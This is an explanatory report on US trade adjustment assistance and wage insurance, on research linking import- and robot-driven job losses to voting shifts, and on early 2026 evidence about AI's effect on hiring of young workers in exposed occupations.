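Access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth year because people without wage insurance found work too. But those with access returned to work about three months sooner. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more in wages, not counting the insurance payments, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average.

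Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance led people to settle for worse jobs, as measured by starting pay, the size and age of the new employers, and how often people changed jobs. They suggest that the subsidy made workers willing to accept lower offers, but that this was offset because they found work sooner and avoided the lower offers that tend to come after a long time without a job. People with access to wage insurance were also no more likely to change industry, though supporters had hoped it would help them move into growing ones.

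The programme's subsidies cost the government less than it saved in unemployment payments and gained in taxes. Training courses rarely bring as good a return.

The estimate's main weakness is that almost half of the employment effect at two years comes from the fall in employment among denied workers. If disability insurance had a smaller effect on approved workers than on denied workers, the estimate overstates what wage insurance achieved. The researchers checked this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but access to wage insurance does not change. The approved group's employment and earnings then fell by about as much as the denied group's had at 50, which supports the method. The main results also come from firms where the researchers expected many workers to use the programme. Other ways of choosing the firms gave gains of roughly $12,000 to $22,000.

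A large programme might not work as well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims had access to wage insurance, and employers did not know who they were. If millions of people had it, employers might offer lower pay because the government would make up part of the difference. Crowding out could also become a larger problem. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had small or unclear effects, though both had rules that made claiming harder. Canada's required claimants to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germany's required them to apply before they started work.

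Wage insurance also left most of the lost earnings unrecovered. Workers in the approved group had earned about $45,000 a year before their layoffs. Someone just under 50 who had earned that much and then made $68,630 over the next four years fell about $112,000 short of their old pay. An extra $18,260 would have recovered roughly a sixth of that shortfall.

### The people it did not reach

Even if TAA worked as well as its supporters claim, it could help only the workers who enrolled. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. If the job losses had been spread over ten years, they would have averaged 200,000 a year, at least four times the number starting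 training. Some of those trainees had lost their jobs to imports from other countries, so the share of workers displaced by Chinese imports who began training was even lower.

Many workers never had a claim for Trade Adjustment Assistance judged. If nobody filed a petition for a plant, none of its workers could get help. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. After the 1981 cuts, some people seem to have stopped applying because they thought the government had abolished the programme.

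In 2001 the government certified about 145,000 workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but only 33,000, a little under a quarter, received benefits. Some of the rest had probably found work already, and some older workers may have seen little point in a long course. Wage insurance suited older workers better, but programme reports suggest that many people did not know about it. Between 2009 and 2021 a little over 30,000 people received wage insurance payments, averaging about $5,600 each, or roughly $170 million in total.

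TAA also did little for people such as shop staff and builders, whose work had depended on the spending of workers at a factory that closed. A programme for communities hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million, and officials took over three years to start spending the money.

TAA's low coverage was a bigger failure than its results for participants, which critics and defenders have mostly argued about. Much of the problem came from limiting help to people who could show that trade had cost them their jobs. Officials spent a great deal of effort screening out ineligible workers, and in doing so they delayed or excluded many of the people Congress had meant to help. Voters also seem to have punished incumbents more heavily where the government had turned more workers away.

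## How job loss turns into votes

Areas that lost more jobs to imports or robots have mostly moved towards right-wing and nationalist parties. The shifts are usually a few percentage points or less, too small to explain the rise of those parties but large enough to decide a close election. Researchers still disagree about whose votes changed and why. This matters for predicting a backlash to AI, because voters may respond to layoffs by turning against immigrants or the president rather than the technology.

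### Comparing areas instead of people

Ballots are secret, so researchers rarely know how a particular displaced worker voted. Most of them compare areas whose industries were more or less exposed to the same shock. For imports, the method has five steps:

1. Record what share of each area's workers had jobs in each industry before the shock.
2. Measure how much imports grew in each industry across the whole country.
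3. Combine the two into one exposure figure for each area.
4. Use imports into other rich countries to isolate the part of the growth that came from the exporting country.
5. Compare how votes changed in more and less exposed areas, adjusting for differences such as education, race and past voting.

The exposure figure in step 3 is a weighted sum:

Eⱼ = Σₖ sⱼₖ × gₖ

- Eⱼ is the exposure of area j.
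- sⱼₖ is the share of area j's workers who were in industry k before the shock.
- gₖ is the growth in imports of industry k's products, as a percentage of the national market at the start.

Suppose 4 percent of an area's workers make furniture and 2 percent make shoes. If imports grow by 10 percent of the furniture market and 20 percent of the shoe market, the area's exposure is 0.04 × 10 + 0.02 × 20, or 0.8 percentage points. That is close to the US average of 0.71 for Chinese imports between 2002 and 2010.

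Step 4 is necessary because imports also respond to American demand. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports and local furniture jobs may both grow, and a simple comparison would make imports look harmless. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, therefore predicted each area's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Higher American demand for furniture would not raise Chinese sales in those countries, but better Chinese factories would. The method could still give the wrong answer if demand changed in the United States and the other countries at the same time.

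Comparing areas doesn't show which people changed their votes. If a town loses 3 of every 100 jobs and the Republican share rises by 2 points, the new Republican voters may be displaced workers, their neighbours or shopkeepers who lost customers. The share can also rise because some people stopped voting and others started. And if a shock moves votes by the same amount everywhere, the comparison won't detect it, because it measures only differences between areas.

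### Imports from China

Autor and colleagues used this design to study American elections from 2000 to 2016. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The gains went to the more conservative half of the party, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats.

But the Republicans' total share of House votes did not rise in exposed areas. They gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide a seat, while the Democrats gained in districts that were not close. The effect was modest in presidential elections, where everyone chooses between the same candidates. Compared with 2000, the more exposed counties gave the Republican about 0.9 points more in 2008 and about 1 point more in 2016. Both estimates fall just short of the usual standard for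 statistical significance.

Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties where most people were non-Hispanic whites, and liberal Democrats in the other counties. There, liberal Democrats' chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points by 2016, while moderate Democrats' chance again fell. Autor and colleagues caution that splitting the data this way makes chance findings more likely.

Exposure to Chinese imports had no visible effect on which party won House seats until 2010, although most of the growth in those imports had happened by 2008. In the 2010 election, many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, won seats in Congress. Economic harm may need a political movement to turn it into votes, and that can take years.

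Import competition from China helped radical-right parties in Western Europe, such as the National Front in France and the Freedom Party in Austria. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 national elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured the growth in Chinese imports per worker in 198 regions, and used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the growth caused by conditions in China. The radical right's vote share was about 0.7 percentage points higher in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, a noticeable difference for parties that averaged 5 percent of the vote.

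Job loss can also help the left. Che and colleagues found that exposure to Chinese imports hurt Republican presidential candidates in elections from 1992 to 2008. Autor and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to differences in period and method, but the direction of the vote may also depend on what the parties are offering at the time.

### The North American Free Trade Agreement

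The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs on Mexican goods from January 1994. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2022) measures how much tariff protection each US county stood to lose. It averages the 1990 tariffs that covered the county's industries, giving more weight to industries that employed many local people and in which Mexico was a strong exporter. This average was about 7.7 percent for the most exposed quarter of counties and close to zero for the least exposed.

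Choi and colleagues used the date of the agreement to isolate the cause, so they did not need other countries' imports. Employment in exposed and unexposed counties followed the same path until 1993. By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen about 5 to 8 percent relative to the least exposed. People did not move away, and public help made little difference. Even on the most generous estimate, the increase in petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only about 5 percent of the lost jobs.

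The most exposed counties, many of them in the upper South, had been the most likely to vote Democratic. By the early 2000s they had moved about five points towards the Republicans in presidential elections, relative to the least exposed, and were voting at least as Republican as any other group of counties. The estimated shift is smaller when Choi and colleagues allow counties with few college graduates to follow a separate trend. But people without degrees were also more hostile to free trade, so this adjustment may remove part of the effect of exposure.

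To find out who was changing, Choi and colleagues used a survey of about 750 people interviewed in 1992 and again in 1994. Over those two years, 26 percent moved towards the Republicans on a seven-point scale of party loyalty. People who had wanted limits on imports in 1992 were eight percentage points more likely to move than everyone else. The gap remained after adjusting for views on abortion, immigration, health reform and gay people in the military. The people who favoured import limits had said so before Congress passed the agreement, so they can't simply have adopted the views of a new party.

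People who already agreed with the Republicans on social issues moved the most. In the published version of the study, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024) report that whites moved more than others, especially white men and whites without a degree. This fits the historian Timothy Minchin's explanation that many of these voters had sided with Republicans on guns and abortion for years but stayed Democrats because the party protected their jobs. In his account, they lost their main reason to stay when a Democratic president signed the trade deal.

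### Robots

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) applied the same design to industrial robots instead of imports. It estimated the exposure of 722 local labour markets from their mix of industries and the number of robots per thousand workers each industry added between 2011 and 2015. It then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with a Republican gain 0.294 standard deviations larger. The link held when the study compared areas within the same state, adjusted for trade and offshoring, or predicted exposure from robot adoption in other countries.

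Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Autor and colleagues calculate that she would also have won them if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both claims can be true, because the margins were so narrow that any of several causes could have changed the result. For the same reason, neither implies that robots or imports were the main source of Donald Trump's support.

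The robot estimate may partly reflect other causes. The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, so four years of new installations displaced few people directly. Places that added robots were often manufacturing areas that had been losing jobs for decades, and it is difficult to adjust for this long decline.

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupation each person would probably have had before robots spread, given characteristics such as age and education, rather than using the person's current job, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. They then measured exposure by combining this estimate with how easily machines could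 do that work and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for their views on immigration and their sense of losing status. Comparisons between regions hid part of this pattern, because automation creates winners and losers in the same place.

Many of the voters who react to automation have not lost a job. Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) followed the same people over time in household surveys from three European countries. He focused on routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, whose tasks follow set procedures that software or machines can take over. Support for right-wing populists was strongest among those who still had routine jobs while their occupations shrank. They were not especially poor, and Kurer attributes their votes to a fear of losing social status.

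### Five routes from loss to vote

The studies suggest several ways a layoff, or the prospect of one, can change votes. The last column of the table is an inference from what happened with trade and robots.

| Route | Who changes their vote | Likely target after AI layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Displaced workers and their families | AI, if the employer names it as the cause |
| Local decline | Anyone in the area, including people in secure jobs | The government in power |
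| Lost status | People still working in shrinking occupations | Often immigrants or other social groups |
| Distrust of incumbents | People who think politicians caused the losses | The party responsible, and AI if that party promoted it |
| Misplaced blame | People who lost out to machines but suspect foreign competition | Trade and immigration |

Lost income can't account for most of the shift towards the radical right. Colantone and Stanig tested whether some groups responded more strongly to Chinese imports in a survey of about 60,000 Europeans. Service workers and public employees moved towards the radical right about as much as others in their region, even though they did not compete with Chinese factories. Unemployed people did not respond significantly more than everyone else. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people voted on the condition of their community as well as their own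 finances.

The American figures support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues estimate that the most exposed counties lost about 1.8 to 3.4 jobs per 100 residents. Americans cast about 37 presidential votes per 100 residents in 2000, so a five-point shift means nearly 2 residents in 100 switched from Democrat to Republican. If the only people who switched were those who lost these jobs, more than half of them would have had to do so. That is implausible, since many of them did not vote or were already Republicans. More people lost a job than these totals show, because some soon found another, but probably not enough to account for the shift.

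Loss of status and loss of income are hard to separate, because one often brings the other. Autor and colleagues draw on economic models in which hardship makes people identify more strongly with a group, such as the white working class, and then favour policies that seem to defend it. Politicians can encourage this by campaigning on divisive issues to bring out their core supporters. A simpler possibility is competition for public money. When local tax revenue falls and more people need benefits, each group may support the party it trusts to protect its share.

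Distrust can also explain why people who lose out often vote for protection instead of more generous benefits. Colantone and Stanig argue that voters doubt governments will keep their promises to compensate them, partly because companies can move to countries with lower taxes. Radical-right parties offer limits on trade, which cost the government nothing up front, and often also promise lower taxes. On this account, governments' past failures to compensate voters make them less interested in the next offer. In a summary of their article, Stanig and Colantone (2018) warn that globalisation may not be sustainable unless its losers receive compensation, but their study did not test whether aid would have changed anyone's vote.

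### Economic or cultural causes

Many political scientists attribute the rise of populism more to culture than to lost jobs. Diana Mutz made this case in *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), using a survey that questioned the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. People whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move towards Trump. Those who moved tended to worry about the standing of white Americans at home and of the United States abroad, including the threat from China.

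The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed the data and disputed Mutz's conclusion. Some attitudes that Mutz counted as signs of status threat, such as opposition to trade deals, may reflect people's economic interests. A factory worker who dislikes imports from China could be defending a wage, national pride or both, and Morgan argued that the survey data could not distinguish these motives. Mutz's evidence does count against the idea that new Trump voters had recently become poorer. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on local decline or fear of future losses, since both affect people whose own finances are stable.

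In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), Yotam Margalit accepts that economic shocks raise support for populists but argues that they explain only a modest part of it. He distinguishes between a cause that tips a close election and one that explains why populists have millions of voters. He also warns that surveys can mislead, because supporting a populist may lead people to describe the economy more gloomily.

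The European estimates suggest that Margalit is largely right about imports. If we extend Colantone and Stanig's result to the average region, Chinese imports account for about 1 percentage point of the radical right's 5 percent vote share. The other four-fifths has other causes, which may include other economic shocks. But a single shock that explains a fifth of a party's vote is important, and the total effect could be larger if losses in some areas also changed politics elsewhere. NAFTA may have done this by turning unions against the Democratic president. Choi and colleagues point out that the party would have lost organisers and votes across the country from such a rift, which a comparison between counties can't detect.

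The two explanations may also depend on each other. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig, 2019) treats them as partly competing and partly complementary. The NAFTA study supports this, since free trade changed the votes of social conservatives much more than those of liberals, even when both opposed it. An economic shock could therefore push voters towards whichever party they already agree with on other issues. If AI displaces mainly liberal graduates in large cities, their anger could benefit the left.

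### Who gets the blame

Workers who can see what has replaced them have sometimes attacked it. In Britain, sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill in 1768, and the Luddites broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1813. The government sent 12,000 troops to stop the Luddites. In the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s, farm workers opposed threshing machines. A study cited by Frey and colleagues found that unrest was about 50 percent more likely in places that had adopted the machines. Few of these workers could vote, and they lost because the government believed the new technology was essential to Britain's trade.

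Modern voters have rarely had the chance to vote against automation. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which had been lost to automation, and blamed trade deals and China. In *Misattributed Blame?*, published in 2022, Nicole Wu used a national survey from the 2016 election to test whether voters also misplace the blame. Workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after adjusting for the usual explanations of these views. Wu concludes that people tend to blame foreigners for harm caused by technology.

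Some workers do identify automation as a cause, however. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35 percent cited technology replacing jobs as one reason, and 32 percent cited jobs going overseas. Those who cited technology may still have voted on trade, because no major candidate was offering to restrict robots.

NAFTA suggests that an economic change can become a political issue of its own when it has a name, a date and a president who signed it. In 1992 the businessman Ross Perot won 19 percent of the presidential vote after warning of a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went to Mexico. Over a third of registered voters watched at least part of his televised debate about the agreement with Vice President Al Gore. The later easing of trade with China involved more imports, but network news programmes covered it much less, and its effect on voting was slower and less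 consistent.

AI is easier to blame than robots were because many employers now name it when they announce job cuts, and workers who hear that explanation have less reason to suspect immigrants or imports. When employers give no reason, workers are more likely to blame the government or foreigners. Backlash against AI itself is most likely where the government visibly promotes it and a serious candidate campaigns against it.

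## Whether helping the losers softens the political reaction

Nearly all of the best evidence that compensation can soften a backlash comes from one US programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Places where the government approved more TAA claims turned slightly less against incumbents and free trade than places where it refused more. These effects may not come from retraining, because TAA also gave people income and help with health insurance. Newer research suggests that aid can make the reaction worse if it arrives late or goes to places where people had barely noticed a problem.

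### Approved and refused claims

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used petitions for TAA as a record of where foreign competition had cost jobs. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), Cambridge University's summary of the study, reports that the data cover 22,287 petitions from 1996 to 2004, on behalf of about 2.1 million workers. Margalit matched them to layoffs and presidential votes in 3,111 counties. In simplified form, the test is

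V = −(p − c × A) × J

- V is the change in the president's vote share in a county, after allowing for other influences.
- J is the number of jobs lost to foreign competition, relative to the size of the county.
- A is the share of the affected workers whose claims the government approved.
- p is the penalty for each lost job where the government refuses every claim.
- c is the part of that penalty that disappears where it approves every claim.

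Margalit found that between 2000 and 2004, the incumbent president lost fewer votes over layoffs where the government approved more workers' claims for assistance. This suggests that compensation softens the political reaction.

George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 this way, or one for every 7.1 jobs that went to foreign competition. About half of voters had already opposed Bush in 2000, so the rate among the rest was closer to one for every 3.5 jobs. Job losses to American competitors did not have the same effect. Margalit suggests that voters react more strongly when they can see a foreign country as the "villain".

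According to excerpts from the study on the political science website Good Authority, Bush lost about 0.2 percentage points nationally, as much as he would have lost from a half-point rise in unemployment. He lost more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties, and his loss in Wisconsin was larger than the swing needed to change the state's result. Even if approving every claim had removed the entire loss, he would have gained only about 0.2 points nationally, though that could have mattered in a close state.

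Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, studied demands for tariffs rather than voting. American industries can ask the government for antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Kim and Pelc traced 25 years of these requests to the counties they came from. Counties with a history of successful petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) made fewer requests, after allowing for their exposure to imports. Refused petitions had no such effect, as Equitable Growth notes. The pattern also held within the steel industry, a heavy user of antidumping duties. In The Hill's *China should demand that the US compensate American workers hurt by trade*, Pelc argued that China has its own reasons to want these workers looked after, because neglected workers push for tariffs.

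In *Trump and trade*, Ritchie and You (2021) found that in 2016, counties where the government approved a higher share of petitions gave Donald Trump a lower share of the vote in both the Republican primary and the general election. The differences were statistically significant but modest. The primary result is more informative, because a county's Democratic lean would not necessarily lower Trump's share of the vote against other Republicans.

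### Why aid may not be the cause

Officials did not approve claims at random. A county with many refusals may have lost its jobs for reasons other than trade, such as automation or bad management. Local unions filed about 12 percent of petitions from 1991 to 2019 and may have helped with many more. Members of Congress sometimes contacted the Labor Department about particular cases. A county with strong unions and an energetic representative might therefore get more approvals and also vote differently. Margalit considered and rejected the explanation that officials had refused more claims in Democratic-leaning counties, but this kind of study can't rule out every other difference between counties.

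Another problem with the tariff study is that successful aid petitions could precede fewer tariff requests even if the aid satisfied nobody. The government approves petitions from plants that move production abroad. A company that now imports its own goods has little reason to ask for tariffs on them, and closed plants can't ask for any. The steel result makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it compares places within a single industry. A commentary from the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, adds that antidumping duties are only one form of protection. Companies may have asked for other kinds of tariff instead.

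All three studies also infer individual behaviour from county-level data, which *Small Dollar Donations and Globalization* (Bisbee, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls a persistent challenge in research on trade and politics. About 200,000 workers received TAA in 2010, a peak year, or roughly one for every 650 votes cast in the 2012 presidential election. Recipients' own votes could account for a small effect, but a shift of several points across a whole county would have to include relatives, neighbours and colleagues who saw how the government had treated them.

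### Late help and unwelcome news

By the 2000s the law gave investigators 40 days to decide a petition. In 2009 the average decision took 153 days, largely because the office had too few staff. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, examined what these delays did to votes. Like Hyman's study of earnings, theirs relies on the fact that supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload. It has three steps:

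1. Estimate how slow each of 192 investigators tended to be, after allowing for the year, industry, state and features of the petition.
2. Average the slowness of the investigators who happened to handle each county's cases, giving more weight to petitions that covered more workers.
3. Compare changes in the vote between counties that got slow investigators and counties that got fast ones.

Balcazar and Lee expected the strongest effects where unions were strong, because union members tell one another how their claims are going. They also matched the delays to surveys of more than 200,000 people.

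| Outcome | Extra delay | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, most unionised quarter of counties | about 100 days | +2.8 to +3 |
| Union members who disapprove of the president | about 72 days | +4.4 |
| Union members' support for an active US role abroad | about 72 days | −2.8 |
| Union members' trust in government | about 103 days | −9 |

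Long waits for a decision changed votes about as much where the government eventually approved the claims as where it refused them, so approval did not make up for the delay. Union members' views on trade and immigration hardly changed, and the questions about America's role abroad were mostly about using troops. Union members seem to have been angry at the president, and people outside unions did not share that anger.

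The real effect is probably smaller than the 3-point shift. The estimated gap in the 2016 vote between counties with heavy and light exposure to Chinese imports was about 1 point, and slow paperwork is unlikely to have had three times the effect of the competition that cost people their jobs. But the method deals with selection better than a comparison of approval rates does, and the direction of the result is plausible.

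Aid can also alert people to a danger they hadn't noticed. In *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, Kim and Gulotty (2024) studied the years from 1990 to 2007 and used an administrative feature of TAA to separate the effect of access to aid from that of job losses. In areas where imports had done little harm, compensation reduced votes for incumbents. They call this a "consternation effect". People in a badly hit town already know that trade has hurt it, but people elsewhere learn of the danger from the aid. Governments may underinvest in compensation for this reason. A fund for workers displaced by AI could have the same effect if a government announced it before many people had lost jobs.

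### When a government takes help away

Evidence from Britain covers the reverse case, in which the government reduced support. From 2010 it cut many welfare benefits to lower its deficit, and the cuts fell much more heavily on some districts than on others. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) used results from all British elections since 2000 and a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. It found that the people and districts most exposed to the cuts moved more towards the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, and also expressed more dissatisfaction with politics. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than four percentage points, and Fetzer concluded that Remain could have won without the cuts.

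The districts that lost the most benefits were also poorer on average, and many had been declining for decades, so the effect of the cuts is hard to isolate. The study's advantage over the American ones is that its survey of individuals can show whether the people who lost benefits were the ones who changed politically. People may resent losing a benefit they relied on more than they would appreciate getting a new one, so the British case is stronger evidence against cutting support during a transition than for adding to it.

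### Whether retraining can take the credit

A typical TAA recipient got about twice as much in income support as in training. A county with more approvals got more of both, along with more help with health insurance, so the studies of votes could have had the same results even if retraining had no political effect.

Few of the workers behind these results took a course. The programme's take-up and training rates in the 2000s imply that only about 15 of every 100 approved workers got training. The timing also counts against training as the explanation, because courses were long and participants still earned less than similar workers years later. Someone who lost a job in 2002 would have gained little from a course by the 2004 election, whereas the income support arrived while they were still out of work.

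Training might change votes without raising pay, for example by giving people a reason to expect something better. Researchers could test this by linking participants in randomized trials to public voter rolls, which record who voted and, in many states, party registration. Until someone does, the case that retraining reduces backlash rests on an effect that might come entirely from the money, or from the government's admission that trade had harmed them.

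### "Burial insurance"

Unions used to call TAA "burial insurance", a name that reflects a more basic objection. Workers want to keep their jobs and regard compensation as a payment for giving them up. In 1976, American shoe manufacturers asked for protection from imports. The trade commission found unanimously that imports had seriously injured the industry, and five of its six members recommended protection, alone or combined with other measures. President Gerald Ford refused and instead offered the industry's workers faster access to TAA.

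Equitable Growth adds that the government sometimes used TAA as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses. Compensation also does little for people who still have jobs, including the European workers in shrinking occupations who turned to the populist right.

The US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 offer some support for the objection. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2023 they had not raised employment or earnings in the areas they protected, but those areas still moved towards the Republicans in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Voters seem to have rewarded an attempt to protect their jobs even though it failed. A government that offers money may therefore be competing with a promise of protection that appeals to people whether or not it works.

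Defenders of compensation can argue that TAA's weak results justify a larger programme, because it influenced votes despite being small, slow and little known. It may also have made trade deals easier to pass. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) finds, from votes on eleven free trade agreements, that members of Congress were more willing to support a deal when they expected TAA money. *Compensating the losers* finds that from 1980 to 2004, pro-trade members who represented more exporters were more likely to vote to increase TAA's funding.

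But support in Congress did not produce lasting acceptance among voters. TAA was at its most generous after 2009, and in 2016 Americans elected a president who promised to tear up trade deals. The Cato Institute cites a finding that 70 percent of legislators who opposed freer trade also backed more spending on TAA, which suggests that the aid did not win many of them over. It argues that a special programme for trade leads voters to see trade as an unusually harmful cause of job loss, and would rather help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs.

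Kim and Pelc's evidence allows a more favourable reading. In *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (2020), they found that TAA became less responsive to import competition after the 1990s, as opposition to trade grew. The areas where it responded least were more likely to shift towards Trump. If that link is causal, the turn against trade happened partly because compensation fell behind the losses. But those places may also have had weak unions and few people to file petitions, and would have shifted anyway.

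A bigger programme would not necessarily have prevented the political reaction. Denmark and Sweden protect displaced workers' earnings better than most countries, yet the Danish People's Party won 21 percent of the vote in 2015 and the Sweden Democrats won just over 20 percent in 2022. Both campaigned mainly against immigration, so their success is weak evidence about anger over lost jobs. But it fits Noland's (2019) warning in *Protectionism under Trump* that if identity or cultural values drive the demand for protection, it is unclear what economic policy can do to reduce that demand.

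## What the record implies for white-collar workers exposed to AI

Most people in the studies of layoffs and retraining were factory workers or had low incomes. AI's abilities overlap most with the tasks of better-paid office workers, who tend to have more education and savings. By late 2026, economists had found no widespread job losses caused by AI. The clearest change was a shortage of jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and researchers disagree about how much of that shortage AI caused.

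### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends a payroll study to June 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's household survey. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studies the jobs that workplaces add and cut. *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (California Policy Lab, 2026) covers claims for unemployment benefits.

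| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at firms that use the payroll company ADP, to June 2026 | A 19 percent shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and no comparable gap among experienced workers |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 25, June to August 2026 | No significant rise compared with earlier summers |
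| California Policy Lab | Unemployment insurance claims, to May 2026 | No surge in exposed occupations overall, but an increase among exposed workers with degrees |
| Esposito and Zhang | Jobs added and cut at US workplaces, to early 2026 | No difference by AI exposure |

The 19 percent shortfall comes from comparing 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 81 percent (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Work Shift compares the 19 percent with 13 percent a year earlier, but the 13 percent came from a different calculation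 that adjusted for changes at each firm.

AI is a plausible cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI model Claude, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for interest rates and remote work.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, however, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample of firms it falls from 19 to 6 points, which could be due to chance. This adjustment may hide some of AI's real effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college. But exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap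 is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with a shortage of jobs exposed to AI, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who went back to university drops out of their sample. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in summer 2026. If AI is reducing the number of office jobs for beginners, most of those beginners seem to be finding other work. Studies by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, Yale University's Budget Lab and economists at Anthropic, all cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found little effect on the workforce as a whole.

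US employers announced 116,175 job cuts that they blamed on AI from January to August 2026. That equals about 7 percent of the workers who would lose their jobs in eight months at the 2023–25 rate, and some of the announced cuts may never happen. Some employers may use AI as an excuse, while others may avoid mentioning it because they fear bad publicity.

Unemployment claims record people who have lost jobs. According to the California Policy Lab, the economist Ben Hyman, who co-wrote the California study, said it found no large-scale layoffs but did find patterns worth watching in the San Francisco Bay Area and some technology-heavy industries. However, claims miss many job losses. Fortune reports that nearly 75 percent of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022. Claims also can't show a fall in hiring, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim.

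### Missing hires and mass layoffs

The shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged over the same period.

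Studies of earnings losses and much of the public help for displaced workers, such as wage insurance, depend on knowing when a mass layoff happened, who the employer was, and what the workers earned. A 23-year-old whom no firm has hired has no previous wage to insure, and nobody can file a petition about a job that an employer never advertised.

Evidence on people who graduate in a recession may be a better guide to what these beginners lose. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite studies showing that such graduates can earn less for years. The policy researcher Rachel Lipson, in a paper summarised by Work Shift, cites evidence that less advantaged graduates suffer larger long-term wage losses.

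A recession reduces hiring in most occupations and then ends. AI may be reducing hiring in only some occupations, so beginners can look elsewhere. Total employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP records fell by only about 2 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. But hiring in the exposed occupations may never return to its old level. Beginners who had hoped to enter them could therefore lose less at first than people who graduate in a recession, but take longer to recover.

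Many junior jobs also train people for senior ones. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, gives the example of financial analysts, who learn skills they later need as financial managers. In Gaur's model of the labour market, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. Young people also respond by choosing different first jobs, which spreads the effects on pay more evenly. A count of the jobs AI eliminates today could therefore miss later effects on people who never got the experience.

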